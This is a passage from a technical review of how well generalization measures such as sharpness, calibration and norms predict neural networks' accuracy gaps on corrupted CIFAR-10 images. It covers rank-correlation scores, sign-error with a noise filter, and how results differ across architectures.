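All the scores are low. Dziugaite and colleagues convert Ψ into an average rate of wrongly ordered pairs, $(1-\Psi)/2$. The highest score for either train-to-shifted gap is 0.29, which means that about 35 percent of pairs are ordered wrongly on average. On CIFAR-10-C the best score is 0.21, or about 40 percent. For the clean gap, the best measure scores 0.19, compared with 0.52 in the older benchmark. These two figures are not directly comparable because the studies differ in architectures, stopping rules, formulas and the weighting of hyperparameters, but the difference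 suggests that much of the older success depended on its setup.

Even a perfect measure would not reach a Ψ of 1, because when two runs have nearly equal gaps, chance in the choice of test images can decide which gap appears larger. Ψ gives such pairs the same weight as any other. Dziugaite and colleagues criticized the older benchmark for not filtering them out, and the newer Ψ does not filter them out either. Nakai and colleagues do not report how a noisy version of the true gap would score, so it is unclear how much of a measure's shortfall from 1 is unavoidable.

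### Separating the drop from overfitting

Most scores are lower for the drop than for the train-to-shifted gap. The drop is that gap minus the clean gap. For `sharpness.magnitude.init`, the score falls from 0.21 to 0.09 on CIFAR-10-C and from 0.29 to 0.13 on CIFAR-10-P. This measure also predicts the clean gap, so much of its success under noise probably comes from detecting ordinary overfitting.

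The input-gradient norm loses much less, falling from 0.18 to 0.15 on CIFAR-10-C and staying at 0.22 on CIFAR-10-P. It has the highest score of all forty measures for both drops. This makes sense because the norm describes how the loss responds to small changes in the image. But a score of 0.22 means that about 39 percent of pairs are in the wrong order.

Rank correlations do not add up as the gaps do, so one cannot divide a score exactly into a part from overfitting and a part from noise. The separate results for learning rate and weight decay do give a clearer picture. These are the pooled scores of the input-gradient norm:

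| Target | Only learning rate varies | Only weight decay varies |
|---|---|---|
| Clean gap | 0.26 | −0.25 |
| Train-to-shifted gap, C | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Train-to-shifted gap, P | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Drop, C | −0.08 | 0.25 |
| Drop, P | 0.05 | 0.37 |

The overall score of −0.03 for the clean gap therefore hides two moderate correlations with opposite signs. When the learning rate varies, the measure correlates positively with the clean gap and has almost no relation to the drop, so it predicts the train-to-shifted gap mostly by detecting overfitting. When weight decay varies, the measure correlates positively with the drop and negatively with the clean gap.

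Weight decay itself may explain this. When only weight decay varies, the norm of the weights has a score of 0.29 for the clean gap but −0.29 and −0.36 for the drops on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P. Stronger weight decay normally makes the norm smaller, so it most likely reduced overfitting in these networks but made them lose more accuracy under noise. A measure that predicts one effect correctly would then tend to get the other wrong. In the linear model considered earlier, a penalty on large weights helped under noise, but that result does not seem to extend to these networks.

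### What the bootstrap intervals cover

Nakai and colleagues publish 95 percent bootstrap intervals for Ψ only for the average of a whole family of measures on one architecture, not for the pooled scores of single measures. On CIFAR-10-P, for example, one-step sharpness scores 0.2919 and `sharpness.magnitude.init` scores 0.2918, but nothing published shows how large a difference between two measures must be to matter.

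The interval is computed by repeatedly drawing measures from the family, and groups of runs for each measure, with replacement, and recalculating the average each time. It depends heavily on which measures are in the family. For the train-to-shifted gap on CIFAR-10-C, the information criteria on NiN have an average score of 0.133, with an interval from −0.171 to 0.325. This family has only three members, with scores of −0.179 (AIC), 0.253 (WAIC) and 0.325 (TIC). Three random draws all select AIC in one case out of 27, or 3.7 percent of the time. That is more than the 2.5 percent that the interval cuts off at each end, so the lower limit is close to the score of AIC alone. The upper limit is close to the score of TIC for the same reason. The interval therefore mostly reflects the disagreement among the three formulas rather than the uncertainty in each one's score.

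The groups also share runs. A SimpleCNN run trained with Adam belongs to five groups, one for each hyperparameter, so an unusual run affects all five. Resampling treats the groups as independent, which will usually make that part of the interval too narrow. Nakai and colleagues therefore describe the intervals as summaries of stability and warn against using them for formal inference. The procedure does not retrain any network, draw new test photographs or change the type of corruption, so the intervals exclude uncertainty from these sources.

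## Sign-error: does the measure get the direction right?

Sign-error is the share of pairs of runs for which a measure wrongly predicts which run has the larger gap. If run A has the larger value of the measure but run B has the larger gap, the pair counts as an error. Signed residuals instead show whether the accuracy forecast for a single run was too high or too low.

The granulated score Ψ averages over hundreds of groups of runs, so a measure can have a positive Ψ and still get the direction wrong almost every time one particular setting changes. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore calculate the sign-error separately for each change of settings and look at the worst results as well as the average.

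### From pairs of runs to an environment

An environment is a pair of settings that differ in exactly one hyperparameter, such as the same network with a weight decay of 0 and of 0.0005. Each setting has several runs with different random seeds, and the calculation compares every run from one setting with every run from the other. Dziugaite and colleagues use ten seeds per setting, which gives 100 comparisons, and Nakai and colleagues use five, which gives 25.

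For a measure $\mu$ and a gap $g$, the error on runs $i$ and $j$ is

$$\ell_{ij}=\frac{1-\mathrm{sign}(\mu_i-\mu_j)\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i-g_j)}{2}$$

The error is 0 for a right direction, 1 for a wrong one and ½ for a tie. Averaging over all $n$ pairs in the environment gives

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac1n\sum_{i,j}\ell_{ij}=\frac12\Big(1-\frac1n\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{sign}(\mu_i-\mu_j)\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i-g_j)\Big)$$

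The last average is Kendall's tau over these pairs. Without ties or weights, the share of wrong directions is $(1-\tau)/2$, which is 0 for a perfect measure, 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a measure that is always wrong. At a score of 0.21, about 40 percent of the directions are wrong.

In an invented example, an environment has two runs per setting. In setting 1, the runs have measures of 1.0 and 1.4 and gaps of 20 and 22 points, respectively. In setting 2, the measures are 1.2 and 1.6, and the gaps are 23 and 27 points.

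| Run in setting 1 | Run in setting 2 | Change in measure | Change in gap | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 20) | (1.2, 23) | +0.2 | +3 | right |
| (1.0, 20) | (1.6, 27) | +0.6 | +7 | right |
| (1.4, 22) | (1.2, 23) | −0.2 | +1 | wrong |
| (1.4, 22) | (1.6, 27) | +0.2 | +5 | right |

One of the four pairs is wrong, so the sign-error is 0.25 and tau is 0.5. The two pairs whose runs share a setting do not count, because those runs differ only in seed. Including them would raise tau to 0.67 and lower the error to 0.17, although they contain no information about the effect of changing the setting.

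### Mean, 90th percentile and maximum

A benchmark has hundreds or thousands of environments, so their sign-errors need to be summarized. The mean sign-error is the summary closest to Ψ. The 90th percentile is the sign-error that 90 percent of environments do not exceed. The robust sign-error is the maximum over all environments in a chosen family.

Here are three invented measures and a coin flip, each with 100 environments:

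| Predictor | Sign-errors | Mean | 90th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.2 in every environment | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| V | 0 in 80 environments, 1 in 20 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| W | 0 in 95 environments, 1 in 5 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 expected in every environment | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

U and V have the same mean sign-error, although U is moderately reliable in every environment and V fails completely in a fifth of them. The maximum sign-error separates U from V, but it is the same for V and W, and it makes W look worse than a coin flip.

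### Discounting differences that may be noise

Chance can decide the order of two nearly equal gaps, so Dziugaite and colleagues weight each pair by how certain its direction is. Let $\epsilon$ be half the observed difference between the two gaps, written as a fraction, and let $m$ be the number of test images.

1. If both measured gaps are within $\epsilon$ of their true values, the true gaps are in the same order as the measured ones.
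2. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of $m$ independent results is likely to be from its expected value. It puts the probability of an error of $\epsilon$ or more at no more than $2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$.
3. If the errors for the two runs are independent, both gaps are within $\epsilon$ with a probability of at least $\chi=(1-2e^{-2m\epsilon^2})^2$.
4. The weight of the pair is $w=\max(0,\ \chi-0.5)$.

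The sign-error of the environment then becomes the weighted average $\sum w\ell/\sum w$. With 10,000 test images, $\chi$ rises above 0.5 at a difference of 1.96 points, so the filter should discard pairs with smaller differences. In the invented environment, the pairs with differences of 3, 7, 1 and 5 points get weights of 0.46, 0.50, 0 and 0.50. The 1-point pair is the only one the measure gets wrong, so the sign-error falls from 0.25 to 0.

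That zero is too favourable, because the filter has most likely removed a real mistake. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any accuracy, which makes it very cautious. For accuracies near 80 percent, the difference between two independently measured accuracies has a standard error of about 0.57 points, so the cutoff is at about 3.5 standard errors. The filter therefore discards a 1-point difference, even though such a difference has the right sign with a probability of about 96 percent under the usual normal approximation.

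The printed formula also has an error. For small differences, $2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$ is greater than 1, so the term in brackets is negative, and squaring it makes it positive again. For a tie, the bracket is −1 and its square is 1, which gives a tie the largest possible weight:

| Difference in gap (points) | Weight as printed | Weight with the bracket clamped at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
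| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The formula as printed by Nakai and colleagues thus discards only differences between about 0.6 and 2.0 points and keeps the smallest ones. Dziugaite and colleagues give the same expression in their appendix, also without a clamp. The bracket should be $\max(0,\ 1-2e^{-2m\epsilon^2})$, because it is a lower bound on a probability and the multiplication in step 3 is valid only if that bound is nonnegative.

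The mistake can change a result. If the first run in setting 2 had a gap of 22.2 points instead of 23, the wrong pair would differ by only 0.2 points. The printed formula would give that pair a weight of 0.42 and the environment a sign-error of 0.26, whereas the clamped formula would give 0 for both.

The code may not contain this mistake. Dziugaite and colleagues discarded most of their width environments because width hardly changed the gap, whereas the printed formula would probably have kept many of them. Nakai and colleagues give no similar clue. They present the formulas as matching their implementation, but they describe the filter as optional and do not say whether their plotted sign-errors use it. If the code follows the printed formula, near-ties pull sign-errors towards 0.5, especially for hyperparameters that have little effect on the gap.

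A smaller weakness is that Step 3 treats the errors of the two runs as independent, although both runs use the same test images. Adding the two error probabilities instead of multiplying the two success probabilities avoids this assumption and gives $\chi=1-4e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. This moves the cutoff only from 1.96 to 2.04 points. It also makes $\chi$ negative for near-ties, so the existing maximum with zero removes them without a second clamp.

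The choice of $m$, which Nakai and colleagues define as the relevant test-set size, matters more. For a CIFAR-10-P cell, the cutoff falls to 0.35 points if all 310,000 frames count as independent images, but is 1.9 points if they count as about 11,000 effective images, the earlier estimate for strongly correlated frames. The clean-to-shifted drop needs a different bound because each photograph contributes a clean result minus a shifted one, which ranges from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. Hoeffding's inequality then has the exponent $-m\epsilon^2/2$, and the cutoff for 10,000 photographs doubles to 3.9 points.

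Weighting can leave an environment with very few useful pairs. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, equals the number of pairs if all the weights are equal and is smaller otherwise. Dziugaite and colleagues drop environments where it is below 12. The invented environment has an effective sample size of 3.0, so they would drop it rather than count its sign-error of 0. Even 12 is less evidence than it seems, since 12 pairs can come from only seven runs, three in one setting and four in the other.

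When they repeated their analysis without the filter, many measures had a higher mean sign-error but almost the same maximum. They take this as evidence that the filter removes random errors. That is probably part of the explanation, but removing small real differences would also lower the mean, because they are harder to predict. The nearly unchanged maximum is more informative, because it shows that the worst failures do not come from tiny differences.

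### A failure for every measure

Dziugaite and colleagues experimented on clean images. They trained small NiN-type convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying the learning rate, depth, width, dataset and number of training images. They ran each of the 1,000 combinations with ten seeds and excluded 300 of the 10,000 runs because they did not fit the training data well enough. They tested 24 measures, mostly norms, margins and PAC-Bayes quantities, as predictors of the clean gap.

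The published total is 1.6 million pairs of runs. The grid contains 8,000 distinct pairs of settings that differ in one hyperparameter, which make 800,000 pairs of runs, so that total probably counts each pair twice, once in each direction. This does not affect the error rates.

Every one of the 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 1. For each measure, in other words, there was at least one environment where it got the direction wrong for every combination of seeds that passed the noise filter. The results differed considerably between hyperparameters:

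- **Training-set size.** Most measures correctly predicted that the gap shrinks with more data. All 24 formulas include division by the square root of the number of training images, which helps. Even so, some measures based on the Frobenius norm, the root of the sum of squared weights, increased with more data in shallow, narrow networks.
- **Depth.** Every measure failed completely somewhere, and many failed in most environments. One PAC-Bayes measure with noise scaled to the weights did well when depth changed from 3 to 4 blocks of layers but failed from 4 to 5. Almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10.
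- **Width.** The gap barely changed, because all the networks were already large for the task. Only 328 of 4,000 environments, or 8.2 percent, remained after noise filtering. The sign-errors for width therefore describe a small and unusual part of the grid.
- **Learning rate.** Measures based on norms did better than the others.

On SVHN alone, the maximum sign-error over all environments was still 1 for every measure, but the 90th percentile was much closer to zero for many of them. The path norm predicted the direction correctly in every SVHN depth environment. A measure can therefore have a maximum of 1 whether it fails often or only in a small share of environments.

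### When the worst case is useful

Dziugaite and colleagues object to averaging because they treat each measure as a theory of why networks generalize, and a theory that predicts the effect of depth correctly in most networks but backwards in the rest is flawed. An average can hide this flaw, especially if the grid contains many easy environments. For instance, adding more training-set sizes to the grid would improve the mean of most measures without making any of them better at predicting the effect of depth.

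Their results support the objection where failures share a cause. The Frobenius-norm measures had low average errors for changes in training-set size, but their maximum errors showed that they failed on shallow, narrow networks. Nagarajan and Kolter had found the same thing in 2019, but with an analysis designed for that purpose. On SVHN, one PAC-Bayes bound had a sign-error above 0.01 in only ten depth environments, all with very wide networks, low learning rates and the smallest training set (6,250 images). Someone who knows this could avoid the bound when they have little data and reasonably ignore those failures when they have more.

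However, the overall maximum could not distinguish between the measures in this experiment, because all 24 tied at 1. They tied partly because of the number of environments. Suppose a measure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being completely wrong in each environment, independently of the others, and is otherwise right. The chance that its robust sign-error is 1 is then 1 percent over 10 environments and 63 percent over 1,000. Adding environments can raise the maximum but never lower it, so maxima from grids of different sizes are not comparable.

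The maximum also depends on how finely the experimenter divides the runs. In a second analysis, Dziugaite and colleagues pooled all environments with the same change, such as every change from depth 2 to depth 3, regardless of the other settings. The maximum then fell well below 1 for some measures, including the PAC-Bayes measure with scaled noise. They regard this as a weaker test, because pooling hides failures in particular configurations. But it is more relevant for someone who wants to know whether a measure usually predicts the effect of an extra block of layers.

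A measure with a robust sign-error of 1 can still contain some information. To predict the size of the gap, Dziugaite and colleagues fitted a single straight line for each measure to all the runs, choosing the line that minimized the largest average squared error in any of the 1,000 settings. Many measures did better than a constant prediction, although all of them had failed completely on direction in at least one environment.

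The worst case is most useful when it is taken over a family of environments that someone would actually search, such as changes in weight decay for one architecture, and reported with the 90th percentile and the number of environments. It is too strict when a single rare configuration decides the result. None of the three summaries accounts for how serious a mistake is. A pair that differs by 5 points already has practically the full weight of 0.5, so a wrong direction counts practically the same whether the difference is 5 points or 30.

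### Learning rate and weight decay under noise

Nakai and colleagues apply sign-error to the gaps on altered images. Their main example is NiN on CIFAR-10-C, with the train-to-shifted gap as the target. When the learning rate changes, many measures have mean sign-errors near or above 0.5, and in the worst environments their predicted direction is wrong most of the time. When weight decay changes, sign-errors are lower for a broader set of measures, including the calibration measures, the information criteria and several measures based on sharpness or gradients. The pattern is the same for NiN on CIFAR-10-P.

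The rank scores they publish for each hyperparameter allow a partial check. Converting a score with $(1-\tau)/2$ gives the average share of wrong directions without noise weights. The scores appear to compare only runs with the same seed, so they need not match the sign-errors exactly. For NiN on CIFAR-10-C, the percentages of wrong directions are:

| Measure | Gap, learning rate varies | Gap, weight decay varies | Drop, learning rate varies | Drop, weight decay varies |
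|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step sharpness | 33 | 34 | 42 | 32 |
| Hessian trace | 34 | 35 | 42 | 26 |
| Takeuchi penalty (TIC) | 37 | 35 | 45 | 28 |
| Final gradient variance | 38 | 36 | 46 | 28 |
| Expected calibration error | 41 | 36 | 48 | 30 |
| Input-gradient norm | 42 | 41 | 46 | 35 |
| `sharpness.magnitude.init` | 35 | 41 | 49 | 52 |
| Norm of the weights | 60 | 66 | 58 | 77 |

For the clean-to-shifted drop, no measure gets fewer than about 41 percent of directions wrong when the learning rate varies, while several get fewer than 30 percent wrong when weight decay varies. For the train-to-shifted gap, most of the better measures have similar error rates for the two hyperparameters, and `sharpness.magnitude.init` does better for learning rate than for weight decay.

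The contrast that Nakai and colleagues describe for the train-to-shifted gap must therefore depend on something that the rank scores leave out, possibly noise weighting. If weight decay often changes the gap by only about a point, many of those comparisons are close to random, and discarding them would lower the sign-error. Comparing runs with different seeds could also matter. The claim that measures are more reliable for weight decay is well supported for the drop, but for the train-to-shifted gap it depends on how the pairs are chosen and weighted.

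The learning-rate results also limit how far the clean-image findings apply to shifted images. In the experiment by Dziugaite and colleagues, norm-based measures did best when the learning rate changed. In the newer NiN runs, when the learning rate changes, the norm of the weights gets 43 percent of directions wrong for the clean gap and 60 percent for the train-to-shifted gap. The training recipes differ between the studies, but both percentages come from the same networks and norms, so the difference between them is due to the target alone.

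Low error rates for weight decay are less impressive than they look, because a rule that uses no measure does about as well. The norm of the weights predicts the wrong direction for the drop in 77 percent of pairs, so the reverse rule, that a larger norm means a smaller drop, is right for 77 percent. Because weight decay shrinks the weights, this reverse rule mostly amounts to predicting a smaller drop for the run without weight decay. The Hessian trace is right for 74 percent of the same pairs. For the train-to-shifted gap, the reverse rule and one-step sharpness are both right for about 66 percent.

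When weight decay varies, `pac.bayes.magflat` has the lowest sign-error for the drop, at 22 percent. This measure is a PAC-Bayes bound with noise proportional to each weight. Its penalty includes a term that grows as a weight approaches zero, so it too may mainly detect whether a run used weight decay. A stricter test would compare each measure with the best fixed rule for the hyperparameter, such as "less weight decay is better", instead of with a coin flip.

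Nakai and colleagues recommend checking a measure's sign-error for the hyperparameter one intends to search. This check requires accuracies on shifted data for at least some runs in each setting. Someone who has those for the shift of interest can already see which setting does better, so the check is mainly useful if the result carries over to new networks or a different shift.

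## Repeating the test on other architectures

The pooled scores are averages over three architectures, whose separate scores can differ widely. The input-gradient norm has the highest pooled Ψ of the forty measures for the clean-to-shifted drop on CIFAR-10-C, at 0.15. Its separate scores are 0.38 on Network in Network (NiN), 0.05 on SimpleCNN and 0.02 on ResNetV2-32, so NiN accounts for about 85 percent of their sum. The scores of other measures change sign from one architecture to another.

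### Three convolutional networks

Nakai and colleagues trained only convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the image. SimpleCNN has three such layers. NiN adds filters that cover a single position and combine the responses there, so they act like a small network at every point. ResNetV2-32 has 32 layers and uses skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. It also has normalization layers.

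Only the NiN grid varies depth and width. Depth or width is what varies in 432 of its 1,296 groups of runs, or one third, so a NiN score partly measures something different from the scores on the other two grids.

### Calibration works mainly on one network

These are the average Ψ scores of each family for the train-to-shifted gap on CIFAR-10-C:

| Family | NiN | ResNetV2-32 | SimpleCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
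| Calibration | 0.355 | 0.092 | 0.044 |
| Gradients | 0.237 | 0.108 | 0.043 |
| Sharpness | 0.172 | 0.101 | 0.034 |
| Information criteria | 0.133 | 0.062 | 0.026 |
| Norms and margins | −0.037 | 0.029 | 0.002 |
| Size and output | −0.113 | 0.016 | 0.000 |

Calibration's scores mean that it puts about 32 percent of pairs in the wrong order on NiN, 45 percent on ResNetV2-32 and 48 percent on SimpleCNN. A test on NiN alone would greatly overestimate how well calibration predicts on the other two architectures.

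The SimpleCNN score is probably too low, because its CIFAR-10-C results seem to mix five severities. On CIFAR-10-P, which has a single severity, the calibration family scores 0.153 on SimpleCNN, 0.135 on ResNetV2-32 and 0.362 on NiN. The gap between NiN and the other two is smaller than on CIFAR-10-C but still large.

NiN's advantage over ResNetV2-32 must come from dropout, batch size, optimizer, and the depth and width that vary only on NiN, because learning rate and weight decay do not account for it. For the CIFAR-10-C gap, the five calibration measures average 0.24 on NiN and 0.26 on ResNetV2-32 where only the learning rate varies, and 0.28 and 0.21 where only weight decay varies.

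Differences in depth and width are a likely reason that calibration ranks NiNs well. Parameter count differs only in the third of the groups where depth or width varies, so its Ψ of −0.179 over all NiN groups means an average of about −0.54 within that third. Larger NiNs therefore mostly had smaller train-to-shifted gaps. A larger network also tends to fit its training images more closely, which lowers its calibration error on them. Calibration could then rank NiNs well just because it varies with their size. The published tables give separate scores only for learning rate and weight decay, so they can't confirm this.

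Nakai and colleagues checked whether calibration only reflects how well a network fits its training data. They converted all quantities to percentile ranks and used linear regression to predict both the calibration measure and the gap from training cross-entropy and training error. They then correlated the residuals. For expected calibration error (ECE) and the CIFAR-10-C gap, the remaining Ψ was 0.26 on NiN, 0.06 on SimpleCNN and 0.05 on ResNetV2-32. When they also removed the effect of negative entropy, the NiN score fell to 0.14. ECE thus seems to hold some information beyond training fit, but again mostly on NiN. This analysis uses only 290 NiN groups, so its scores are not directly comparable with the 0.355 above.

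### Sharpness and distance from initialization change sign

For the clean-to-shifted drop, some measures do worse than fail on a new architecture: they point the wrong way. The clearest cases are in a column headed τ, which Nakai and colleagues do not define. It is most likely one Kendall correlation over all runs of an architecture, as in the older benchmark by Jiang and colleagues. The table shows it beside Ψ for the drop on CIFAR-10-C:

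| Measure | τ, NiN | τ, SimpleCNN | τ, ResNetV2-32 | Ψ, NiN | Ψ, SimpleCNN | Ψ, ResNetV2-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step sharpness | 0.30 | 0.24 | −0.33 | 0.30 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| Distance from initialization | −0.37 | −0.16 | 0.59 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Hessian trace | 0.37 | 0.18 | −0.36 | 0.39 | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| Input-gradient norm | 0.37 | 0.12 | −0.24 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.34 | 0.04 | −0.31 | 0.38 | 0.04 | −0.09 |

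Among NiN and SimpleCNN networks, sharper ones lost more accuracy under noise, and those farther from their initial weights lost less. Both relationships reversed on ResNetV2-32. Using the distance relationship from the first two architectures to rank ResNetV2-32 networks would put about 80 percent of pairs in the wrong order.

The reversal of sharpness is much weaker in Ψ, where the score of −0.06 is close to zero. One reason is that much of the reversal comes from the learning rate, which makes up only 12 percent of Ψ. On ResNetV2-32, sharpness scores −0.52 for the drop when only the learning rate varies, but 0.33 when only weight decay varies. The weight-decay scores on NiN and SimpleCNN are also positive, at 0.35 and 0.07.

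The identity between the gaps explains what happens along the learning rate. These are the ResNetV2-32 scores where nothing else varies, with CIFAR-10-C as the shifted set:

| Measure | Clean gap | Clean-to-shifted drop | Train-to-shifted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step sharpness | 0.60 | −0.52 | 0.21 |
| Distance from initialization | −0.68 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Takeuchi penalty (TIC) | 0.55 | −0.52 | 0.19 |
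| Expected calibration error | 0.45 | −0.46 | 0.22 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.43 | −0.46 | 0.21 |
| Input-gradient norm | 0.47 | −0.41 | 0.29 |

The third target, the train-to-shifted gap, is the sum of the clean gap and the drop. If the sharper run in a pair has a clean gap 4 points larger and a drop 3 points smaller, its train-to-shifted gap is 1 point larger. Ranking the two runs by sharpness then gives the right order for the clean gap and the train-to-shifted gap but the wrong order for the drop.

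On ResNetV2-32, leaving ties aside, the run that overfits less also loses more accuracy under noise in at least 76 percent of pairs. The score of −0.68 means that the run farther from its initial weights has the smaller clean gap, and so overfits less, in 84 percent of pairs. The score of 0.83 means that the same run has the larger drop under noise in 92 percent. Both must therefore hold in at least 84 + 92 − 100 = 76 percent of pairs.

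In a pair of this kind, every measure is right about one target and wrong about the other. If $q$ is the share of such pairs, then for any measure

$$\frac{\tau_{\text{clean gap}}+\tau_{\text{drop}}}{2}\le 1-q$$

Because $q$ is at least 0.76, the two scores average at most 0.24. So when the learning rate varies on this network, any measure that predicts overfitting well, not just sharpness, will predict the drop in the wrong direction.

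The identity also shows why sharpness can look more consistent than it is. Here are its Ψ scores with CIFAR-10-P as the shifted set:

| Target | NiN | SimpleCNN | ResNetV2-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean gap | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Clean-to-shifted drop | 0.37 | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| Train-to-shifted gap | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Sharpness predicts the train-to-shifted gap about equally well on all three architectures, but for different reasons. It tracks the loss under noise on NiN and ordinary overfitting on ResNetV2-32.

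### Possible causes of the reversal

The learning rate may be a common cause of all the results in the ResNetV2-32 table. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, reports that sharpness was lower at higher learning rates in both ResNets and transformers trained on CIFAR-10. If a higher learning rate also reduces overfitting and increases the drop, sharpness will show the observed pattern even without a direct connection to noise. This would explain why so many measures reverse together.

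Distance from initialization would not explain why ResNetV2-32 differs from the other networks. When the learning rate varies on SimpleCNN, runs farther from initialization have smaller clean gaps, with a score of −0.34. Their drops are also slightly smaller, with scores of −0.10 on CIFAR-10-C and −0.42 on CIFAR-10-P. If higher learning rates move both networks farther from their initial weights, they must affect the drop differently in each network.

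Another possible cause is that a more accurate network has more accuracy to lose. The clean gap is training accuracy minus clean accuracy, and the drop is clean accuracy minus shifted accuracy, so raising clean accuracy alone shrinks the gap and enlarges the drop. Suppose a higher learning rate leaves training accuracy at 100 percent, raises clean accuracy from 88 to 92 percent and raises shifted accuracy from 60 to 62 percent. The network is now more accurate on both test sets, but its drop rises from 28 to 30 points, even though the clean gap falls from 12 to 8 points and the train-to-shifted gap falls from 40 to 38.

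The ResNetV2-32 scores fit this account fairly well. Sharper runs have larger train-to-shifted gaps, so flatter runs probably classify more noisy images correctly if training accuracies are similar. They may not be, because every run lasts 100 passes through the data regardless of how well it fits. The same arithmetic also applies to NiN and SimpleCNN, where sharpness does not reverse. Comparing runs with equal clean accuracy would show whether sharpness is related to the drop beyond this effect.

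Normalization layers could also distort the weight-based measures. If scaling the weights by $\alpha$ leaves the loss unchanged, $L(\alpha\theta)=L(\theta)$, then differentiating gives

$$\nabla L(\alpha\theta)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\nabla L(\theta),\qquad H(\alpha\theta)=\frac{1}{\alpha^2}H(\theta)$$

Doubling the weights halves the gradient part of one-step sharpness and quarters the curvature part. It usually also increases the distance from initialization. Learning rates that produce larger weights would then move the two measures in opposite directions even if no prediction changed.

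This cannot be the main cause, however. Cross-entropy and ECE both score −0.46 for the drop, nearly as low as sharpness, but scaling weights in this way does not affect them because they depend only on the network's outputs. Normalization might still affect the drop itself, since Kim and colleagues restored a close relation between clean and noisy accuracy by recomputing the layers' averages on noisy images.

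Nakai and colleagues did not run experiments to separate these causes. ResNetV2-32 differs from the other networks in its depth and skip connections, and possibly in its normalization, since the description of SimpleCNN and NiN includes no normalization. Training the same ResNet with and without normalization, and comparing runs at equal clean accuracy, would narrow down the explanations.

### Transformers and larger models

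A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses information from all the patches to compute each patch's representation. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 vision transformers and 200 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, the strength of sharpness-aware minimization, augmentation, and mixup, which blends pairs of training images. They kept only networks with at most 1 percent training error, then correlated sharpness with error on clean images and on CIFAR-10-C. Because they used error on CIFAR-10-C rather than the drop from clean accuracy, their correlations are those for shifted accuracy with the sign reversed.

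The test used 12 definitions of sharpness at four sizes of disturbance each, giving 48 correlations with CIFAR-10-C error for each architecture. On ResNet-18, the correlations ranged from −0.62 to 0.24, and about half were positive. On the transformers, 47 of the 48 were negative, so sharper transformers tended to make fewer errors on corrupted images.

The contrast between architectures is clearest with the simplest definitions of sharpness. Worst-case sharpness with no correction for weight size had correlations of 0.10 to 0.18 on ResNet-18 and −0.62 to −0.20 on the transformers. This definition is the most similar to the one-step measure.

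The next table uses a version that does correct for scale. Each weight $w_i$ may change by at most $\rho|w_i|$, and the score is the largest resulting rise in loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues call this adaptive sharpness. The newer benchmark uses the same name for a different measure, which divides the rise in loss by the step length. The ranges cover several values of $\rho$, and a positive value means sharper networks make more errors.

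| Networks | Number | Shifted test set | Correlation with clean error | Correlation with shifted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | up to 200 | CIFAR-10-C | −0.36 to 0.26 | −0.42 to 0.24 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | up to 200 | CIFAR-10-C | −0.68 to −0.18 | −0.63 to −0.18 |
| Vision transformers, ImageNet | 56 | ImageNet-R | −0.42 to −0.34 | −0.27 to −0.20 |
| Vision transformers, ImageNet | 56 | ImageNet-A | −0.42 to −0.34 | −0.45 to −0.36 |
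| CLIP models, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | ImageNet-R | 0.02 to 0.20 | −0.51 to −0.37 |
| CLIP models, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | ImageNet-A | 0.02 to 0.20 | −0.58 to −0.45 |

Only the first two rows concern corruptions. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the usual classes, and ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. The other shifted sets in these ImageNet experiments, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, also consist of different pictures rather than damaged ones. The large-model results show that, under natural shifts, sharpness can correlate with accuracy in the opposite direction from the one expected. The experiments did not include ImageNet-C, so they did not test large models on noise or blur.

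The CLIP results are the best evidence that a high learning rate causes both lower sharpness and more errors on shifted images. OpenAI trained CLIP on a very large collection of images and captions, and fine-tuning adapts it to ImageNet. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that higher learning rates in fine-tuning went with lower sharpness and with more errors on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. Their explanation is that a high learning rate changes CLIP's original features more, and those features were robust because they came from a much larger dataset than ImageNet. This explanation does not apply to ResNetV2-32, which started from random weights and had no robust features to lose.

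A language experiment in the same paper rules out the learning rate as an explanation, because its 50 networks were copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned identically except for the random seed. Their error on one part of a shifted test set ranged from 45 to 95 percent. Worst-case sharpness barely predicted error on the three shifted parts, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.07.

One definition, average-case sharpness, did better on the 56 ImageNet transformers, where it had correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 with error on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. It measures the average rise in loss under random changes to the weights, after dividing the logits by their spread. But on transformers that had first been trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection, its correlations with error on those sets were −0.25 to −0.06. Choosing the best definition from the results on the first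 group of models would therefore not have helped with the second.

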